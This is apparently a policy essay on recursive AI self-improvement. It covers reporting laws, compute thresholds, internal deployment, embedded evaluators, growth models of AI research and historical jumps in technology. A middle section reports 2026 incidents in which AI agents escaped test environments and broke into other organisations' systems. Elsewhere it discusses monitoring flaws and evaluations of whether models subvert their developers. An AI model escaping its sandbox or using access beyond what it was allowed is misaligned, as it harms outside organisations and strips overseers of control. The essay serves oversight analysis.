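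The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses the acceleration argument more directly than any other bill in Congress. As Noahpinion describes it, a developer would have to report an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. That is close to what Sarma and colleagues called the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. But the developer would judge when a model had reached that point, and AI help with research tends to grow gradually, so a company could say in good faith for many months that its model had not reached it yet.

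Neither bill will become law easily. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, far more than they will have. He thinks compulsory incident reports might win that many votes from the two parties combined. Wiblin advocates strong AI laws, and he acknowledges that the signs are unclear.

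### How a compute threshold can miss a breakthrough

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate training compute in advance, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. But the thresholds measure an input rather than what the model can do. If a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, a method that is a hundred times more efficient would reduce that to 10²⁴, a tenth of the European threshold, and a model trained that way would fall below both thresholds.

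Ordinary refinement has the same effect more slowly. If better methods halve the compute needed every year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in three years and four months. Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover many harmless models too, and changing a law takes time. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill with a threshold of 10²⁶, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only through a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

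Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* provides a partial remedy. It lets the Commission classify a model by what it can do, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can also classify a dangerous model that it finds and nobody reported. But officials have to know a model exists before they can classify it, and a group that had found a much cheaper method would have little reason to tell them.

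Legal thresholds also apply to each model separately, so research could accelerate across a whole organisation without any model crossing one. Ten thousand experiments with billion-parameter models, at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, would use about 10²⁴ FLOP in total, but no single model would come near a threshold. If AI systems began to design and run such experiments ten times as fast, the developer would not have to notify anyone.

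Large companies are unlikely to stay below compute thresholds by finding more efficient methods. A company with 100,000 chips and a hundredfold better method would probably apply that method on all its chips, so its next flagship model would cross the threshold as before. The threshold therefore identifies large developers and mainly misses small groups with very efficient methods. For large developers, the harder problem is what they do with a model before releasing it.

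### Models that never leave the company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to do this more as models improve, for two reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers replaces a developer's scarcest and most expensive labour, and may be worth more doing that work than as a product. Keeping its best model internal also stops a company's competitors from studying or copying it.

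Their evidence that this already happens is thin, as they acknowledge, because companies publish so little about it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence, so a law that takes effect on release would not apply to it until then.

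These delays may have been harmless, and companies used some of the time for safety tests. But a model could help build its successor during those months. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, and the model helps build the next one in four months. Outsiders testing the latest public release would always be at least one generation behind, and further behind if the cycle got shorter.

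When a company releases a model, regulators learn about it from customer complaints, outside research, news reports and rivals' measurements, even if the company tells them nothing. A model used only inside the company produces none of this information. This creates a circular problem, according to Kwon and Casper. An agency may have to know how large or capable a system is to establish that the law covers it, but it can demand those facts only once the law applies. By contrast, they note, American inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

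Whether the EU's law covers internal use is still disputed. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper think would include most internal deployment within the EU, but it exempts research and testing before release. Even if Kwon and Casper are right, a developer must submit its detailed model report only when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission would receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures.

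The first test came from a series of incidents in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and got into other organisations' computers. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such internal tests. Both companies replied to the Commission's questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that reading holds up, the AI Office would have a reason to ask about models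 long before their release.

Older warnings about this blind spot are now partly out of date. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reported on a workshop of 20 experts. At the time, the American and British AI institutes had no way to track models in internal use. California has since begun to collect its quarterly summaries. But the experts' main fear, which they called adaptation lag, was that AI-driven research could improve dangerous capabilities within a year, while governments were still learning of the previous improvements. They wanted developers to tell their home governments rapidly about such risks, and they suggested repeated evaluations of internal models and interviews with technical staff. None of the laws in the table requires these evaluations or interviews.

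### Voluntary promises and embedded evaluators

Companies have agreed to some measures that the laws don't require. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might well notice that research had sped up, but the accord gives the public no right to be told.

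In the same month, the US announced a channel to China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could shorten R, the time governments need to respond, because they could start talking at once. It would not shorten L, the time before they learn of a development, because each government can share only what it already knows.

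Embedded evaluators could do more. These are outside researchers who work within a company for weeks or months and see material that it doesn't publish. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers told the American broadcaster NPR that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of NPR's report published by the local station WXPR. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI replied that it expects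 to deepen the arrangement, and that evaluators may ask to speak to other people.

The topics these evaluators are assigned limit them as much as the terms do. OpenAI says the first assessments will concentrate on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and on safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo's team of six will examine over four months. All four concern whether models try to subvert their developers and whether anyone would detect it. A team could complete that work without measuring whether research had doubled in speed. METR has looked at that question directly at Anthropic, so outside evaluators can study it where the company agrees.

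Findings also take time to reach the public. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial review that ended on 11 August, and they published a summary on 22 October, 72 days later. OpenAI received the full 61-page report. It could remove sensitive passages from the public version, and the reviewers could not reveal what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo has better terms on deletions. OpenAI may not delete a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any deletion affects its conclusions.

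OpenAI has also published figures for the perplexity of its base models over time, and suggested using them to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, so lower is better, and a faster decline would suggest acceleration. The blogger thezvi reported the release in early December. Of all the voluntary disclosures, this one comes closest to measuring speed, but it covers models before their later training, and Bengio and colleagues found that a growing share of the gains comes from that later training. OpenAI also decides when to publish new figures.

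Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to make several of these practices law. He proposed five elements for legislation in an essay of 30 November, his second on "pacing" AI development so that safety work can keep up. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them as risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally; independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models; embedded evaluators; safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further; and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to help develop its successors.

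Unlike the other four, the waiting period would help even if nobody outside measured anything, because it slows the loop directly and so lengthens T, the time in which outsiders can still change the outcome. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to try a much shorter version, 14 days, by itself. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Representative Ro Khanna had already said the September plan didn't go nearly far enough and had called for a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

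### How late outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly news gets out of a company in practice. The dates for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

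| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Outsiders knew | Lag after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent gains access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack public on 16 July; OpenAI's part later that month | 3–5 days for the attack, at least 7 for its source |
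| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Public, 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | By September | Confirmation in September | 3–5 months |

The Hugging Face attack became public fastest because the victim discovered it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In the other three cases, outsiders waited about three months or longer to learn what had happened.

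Each lag is the time a developer takes to notice an event plus the time it then takes to tell anyone. Legal deadlines shorten only the second part, since California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. California's deadline may not apply at all, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If the Australian case had qualified and OpenAI had noticed it on the first day, the report would have been due 69 days before the Australian government heard about it.

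Reporting duties also leave officials with incomplete information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office. But she said that Brussels had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. On 6 November the AI Office had to ask both firms how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

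A break-in is in some ways easier to discover than an acceleration. It happens at a particular moment, leaves traces on another organisation's computers, and gives that organisation a reason to complain. Research that gradually doubles in speed does none of these things. If outsiders need three months to hear about a break-in, they could well need longer to hear about an acceleration, particularly since the company itself may take a while to be sure the change is real.

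Outsiders may learn of rapid progress sooner than they learn of break-ins. A company has reasons to delay disclosing a break-in, which is embarrassing and may expose it to lawsuits, but companies often announce rapid progress early because it attracts customers, investors and staff. Frontier developers also release new models every few months, which would eventually reveal a large gain. The four cases in the table are too few to estimate a typical delay, and they leave out any incidents that are still secret, which have longer lags.

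These lags suggest that a waiting period would give governments much time to act only if the developer also had to tell them on the day the wait began. If a government learned of a newly trained model after 84 days, the time it took the Australian government to learn of the Medicare incident, a 14-day wait would have ended ten weeks earlier, and a 90-day wait would leave it six days to act.

### The case against more reporting

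*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, supports more transparency but doubts that officials could write good technical standards for frontier AI. It argues that the field changes too quickly, and that rules drafted now would probably make safety practices worse. It favours having private auditors check whether companies follow their own published plans, as accountants check company finances. It puts the fees for financial audits below 0.1 per cent of a public company's revenue on average, a figure the author obtained with an AI tool. At that rate, a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay less than $50 million. But AI auditors would have no settled standards comparable to accounting principles, so the comparison may understate both the cost and the room for dispute.

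Audits can also cause delays. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that if only a handful of firms qualify as assessors, developers could wait months for an appointment, which established companies could bear more easily than new ones. The bill exempts small laboratories from this requirement and has a federal watchdog review the assessor market every year. These provisions address much of the concern about start-ups, though a company growing towards the thresholds would still face the wait.

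Reports and inspectors can also leak information. Reuters reported in the Straits Times article that AI companies fear evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. In May journalists asked the European Commission how it would protect a powerful model if it got access to one, and its spokesman gave no specifics. The risk depends heavily on what officials ask for. Rivals would want to steal a description of a new training method. They would learn much less from a statement that research is moving twice as fast as last year, although it might still push them to hurry.

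Companies could also formally comply with a reporting law without revealing much. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy. He supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that lawmakers could specify one that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. Officials who relied on such documents might think they knew more than they did.

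Governments can misuse the information and powers they gain, for example to favour some companies over others. Contributors to Noahpinion from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want any new rules to avoid creating an authority that is easy to misuse in this way. They favour laws on incident reporting, whistleblowers and risk management, but would let companies decide whether to publish how far they have automated their own research. They note that companies now disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. Under their plan, companies could therefore withhold the figure that would give the earliest warning of an acceleration. Objections about leaks and misuse are weaker if developers only have to give their own government a few regular measurements of research speed, in confidence, and let an auditor check them.

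## Mathematical models of self-reinforcing AI research

AI systems that help with research speed up the search for further improvements, but those improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Economists compare these two effects with a standard equation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Most models of an intelligence explosion build on it. Researchers use many of these models to study whether better software alone could drive an explosion while the number of chips stays the same, because software can improve much faster than anyone can build chip factories.

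### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. Let R be research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. The equation gives the speed at which A rises:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. At 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, R^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5, the growth rate for the same team falls to 71 per cent of its earlier value once the software is twice as good.

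With a fixed team of people, progress therefore slows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes 41 per cent longer than the last. AI software has still improved steadily because the number of researchers has grown quickly.

When AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R turns the growth rate into A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves, but if λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI does all the work.

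The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | Same length | 7% longer |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| All further doublings | 7.5 years | Never finished | Never finished |

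In the left-hand column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 15 times the length of the first. Software cannot become infinitely good, so some limit must end the process before then, and the equation applies only up to that limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, treats the distance to that limit as a separate quantity in its simulation.

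### What a single breakthrough changes

Suppose a group finds a method that makes its software eight times as efficient overnight. The next table shows how far ahead the group would be in the same three cases, compared with not making the discovery.

| Time since the breakthrough | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 43 times | 8 times | 4.5 times |
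| 5 years | About 4,500 times | 8 times | 3.5 times |

When β is 0.7, the gain shrinks until progress is back on the old trend. The group has skipped three doublings, but it has also used up the ideas that would have produced them, and now has to look for harder ones. When β is 0.5, the better software speeds up research more than the harder ideas slow it down, so the lead keeps growing. This runaway growth would still have happened without the breakthrough, 17 months later.

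To turn a fading process into a runaway one, a discovery would have to change the exponents or let AI take over research that people had been doing. The argument that a few ideas could set off an explosion is therefore strongest for ideas of this kind, such as a method that lets AI systems plan and judge experiments without help. A jump in A can't have this effect, however large it is, so a method that only makes training eight times cheaper would not be enough.

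The exponents also don't determine how fast the process starts. If full automation made research ten times faster from the first day, every period in the first table would be a tenth as long. Ten doublings would take four and a half months in the runaway case and a little over eight months in the fading case. Outsiders who need nine months to learn of a discovery and respond would be too late in both. The tenfold figure is invented, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency is not the same as a dangerous capability. But a process that eventually slows down can still be too fast for anyone to stop, so the initial speed-up from automation matters a great deal. Davidson and Houlden treat it separately from what happens afterwards.

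### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1. Researchers can estimate r from the years when people did the research, because growth can only be steady if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. So r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

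The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses records from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how much stronger it makes the program. The paper converts those gains into equivalent computing time and measures effort by the number of tests. The resulting estimate of r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is just below the threshold of 1 but doesn't rule out a value above it. The paper's middle estimates for four other kinds of software were all above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate.

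Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied the same reasoning to a future in which AI can do every task in AI research and the stock of chips is constant. They compared the past speed of software progress, using a doubling time of about six months, with growth in the number of human researchers in the field. Software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so they concluded that r is probably above 1 and that progress would accelerate. In that case, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create far better ones within months.

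Their result depends on full automation. If people still had to do some tasks, R would not rise in proportion to A. The result does not require a sudden jump, since ordinary improvements would feed back into research.

Tadepalli (2026) collects such estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds one of his own. His list includes two by Ho and Whitfill (2025), from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The last column of the table below gives each central estimate in the equation's terms, assuming that λ is 0.6 and AI does all the research.

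| Source | Kind of software | Central r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 9% longer |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 3% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 7% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 8% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 18% shorter |
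| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 | From no change to 27% shorter |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes this evidence to suggest that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but acknowledges that the data are limited.

Two problems may make these estimates too high or too low. First, several of them measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to operate one. Second, computing power grew about as fast as software improved over the years studied. If some of the software gains came from having more chips to experiment on, researchers alone achieved less than these estimates imply, and a developer with a fixed number of chips would see lower returns.

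### Experiments need computing power

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company had a million AI researchers and the same number of chips as before, most of them might spend their time waiting for results, or they might design better experiments and learn more from each one. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for scarce computing power. When σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

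In Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the condition for a runaway depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is below 1, the available chips limit research effort, and progress can accelerate without limit only if each idea makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider such an effect implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share in research must exceed β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, there is then no runaway if computing power's share is more than a sixth.

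To estimate σ, they collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then measured how much companies increased computing power per employee as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which would allow a software explosion.

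They then tried a second version that counts only experiments near the size of the company's largest model, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computation got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. On that estimate, even unlimited AI labour would achieve little without more chips.

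Both results are uncertain. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, in every year. This assumption matters most for the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first version is sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing power, and one alternative gave a σ of 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. Taken literally, that result would rule out a software explosion unless ideas became easier to find, though Whitfill and Wu describe it as qualitatively similar.

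Computing power may also limit how much developers gain from better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that many past improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might therefore invent excellent methods that are useful only with more chips. But human researchers looked for methods that suit large runs because their companies kept buying chips. If the supply of new chips stopped, they or their AI systems might look for and find methods that don't need more.

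Training time is a further constraint. Eth and Davidson note that training each new generation could take months, and no feedback loop can run faster than its slowest step. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs instead of improving the models. Two doublings of efficiency would cut a 100-day run to 25 days, but the resulting model would be no better.

The worry about small hidden groups also depends on whether small experiments are enough to advance AI research. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, a group with a few dozen chips could not set off runaway progress.

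### Tasks that stay with people

Suppose a research project requires ten tasks that each take a tenth of the staff's time. If AI does nine of them instantly, the remaining task still takes a tenth of the original time, so research is at most ten times faster. To make it a hundred times faster, AI would have to do 99 per cent of the work. Economists call this drag from the slow tasks the Baumol effect.

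Tadepalli's model builds on this effect. He argues that the standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model instead separates efficiency, which is how much research an AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. A software explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people eventually become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover too many tasks.

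He estimated the speed of capability progress from the time horizons measured by the evaluators at METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Assuming that difficulty rises regularly with task length, he calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work left to people. To estimate efficiency progress, he combined one estimate of the falling cost of running models with three estimates for training. He compared progress in both capability and efficiency with the growth of research staff.

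The central estimates of the returns were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above 1, though either could plausibly be below 1. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of his six inputs from the ranges in published work, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. This percentage depends on the ranges he considered plausible, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

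His more robust finding is that efficiency is probably the weaker of the two, as it was in 80 per cent of the draws. Efficiency is also the less certain. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. One of the studies he used implies that efficiency grows by about 9 per cent a year, which gives a return of about 0.1. Another implies that it more than triples each year, which gives a return of about 1.4.

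Tadepalli left out computing power for experiments, and the 49 per cent figure depends heavily on that choice. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process in many of the draws that he counts as explosions. His model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it would treat an AI that chose research directions better than the best people only as more efficient at that task.

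### Gains that run out

Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" because AI is better at some parts of research than others. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a step that AI can improve and half from a step it can't. Making the first step ten times cheaper reduces the total by 45 per cent, and making it free reduces the total by 50 per cent, at which point the spurt ends. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

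*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to harvest robots that can reach only the lower apples. The robots pick these quickly and cheaply, but after that, adding more robots hardly helps. A METR experiment is consistent with this model. AI agents competed with human enthusiasts to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt, while people could keep finding gains at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The evidence is limited, since the agents' results came from a single run on one small model, and a more capable agent may find improvements that these agents could not.

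At first, a temporary spurt looks the same as a lasting acceleration. It can become one if each new generation of AI can find harder improvements as the easier ones run out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise finds that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

A spurt or an explosion could also be confined to work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Tests of programming skill would then show very rapid progress while the wider economy barely changed.

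### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the present, partial use of AI in research is already enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1. The returns to research, which they take to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year.
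2. The effect of efficiency on capability. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The effect of capability on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

Since they didn't know the third number, they calculated how large it would have to be. Each additional index point would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency would nearly double research effort, which would be just about enough to produce the next doubling.

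They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a later Claude model makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound rate of about 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

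The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions, and programming is only one part of research. A lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent a point is an average, and the effect has been growing. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold.

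The first of the three numbers is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself therefore depends mainly on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. In a note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of the researchers called these numbers "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

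The calculation also leaves out money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and staff to build even better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is slower than the software loop, but the two add together and could exceed the threshold when software alone falls short. Outsiders would be more likely to notice such an acceleration, because it would involve new data centres.

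### Which measurements would help

These models show which quantities matter, but they can't supply the values of those quantities under conditions that have never occurred. Every estimate of r comes from a period in which people did nearly all the research. Nobody knows whether a million copies of one AI system would duplicate each other's work more than a million people would, which would lower λ, or coordinate better, which would raise it. The returns may also change as the easy ideas run out, so even an accurate figure for 2026 might be wrong by 2028.

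Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments would help more than further analysis of old figures. To address the disagreement over computing power, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its research teams randomly chosen numbers of staff and amounts of computing power, and compare how much they achieved. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

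The companies already have other figures internally. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast each company's algorithms are improving, how it divides its research budget between people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of its technical advances comes from AI.

A government that wanted to prevent an explosion would need the same data. Tadepalli suggests that it should slow efficiency progress before capability progress, because an explosion is impossible in his model if efficiency returns stay at or below 1. At his central estimate, returns would have to fall by only about 6 per cent. If the true value is 2, they would have to fall by half, and if it is 0.8, no slowdown is necessary. Officials could not tell which case applied without better data from inside the companies.

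## Sudden advances in other technologies

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so some researchers look to older technologies to see how often progress jumps ahead of its trend. The largest collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. It covers 38 trends (37 in some summaries), from the size of ships to the strength of explosives. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend. Another 53 events produced smaller jumps, or jumps from a trend too uncertain to predict from.

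### How to measure a jump in years

The researchers measured a discontinuity by calculating how long the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain, then subtracting the time that had actually passed. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

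Explosives can be compared by their power per kilogram relative to TNT. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, this figure rose from about 0.5 for early gunpowder, around the year 800, to 1.85 for the best chemical explosive of 1942, doubling about every 600 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had a figure of about 4,500. At the earlier rate, that three-year increase of a little over 11 doublings would have taken about 6,800 years.

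Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record for that temperature rose from 4 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 in 1986, an average of 0.41 a year. In 1987, a ceramic called YBCO raised the record to 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this as a 140-year jump, because the 58-kelvin rise took one year instead of the roughly 141 it would have taken at the old rate.

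The superconductor record then kept rising quickly for a while. AI Impacts gives the later rate as 5.7 kelvins a year, but that average runs to 2015 and includes a material that superconducts only under enormous pressure. At normal pressure, the record reached 133 kelvins in 1993 and stayed there until 2026, when physicists in Houston reached 151 (James, 2026, *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record*). Extrapolating the progress of 1986 to 1993 would have led people to expect materials that superconduct at over 300 °C by now. This pattern resembles the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect in AI research.

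The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if other ships followed the same curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Someone who compares AI progress with a steady trend could similarly mistake self-reinforcing growth for a series of separate jumps.

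### What caused the ten largest jumps

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Building in stone on a colossal scale |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
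| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A faster cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a busy crossing |
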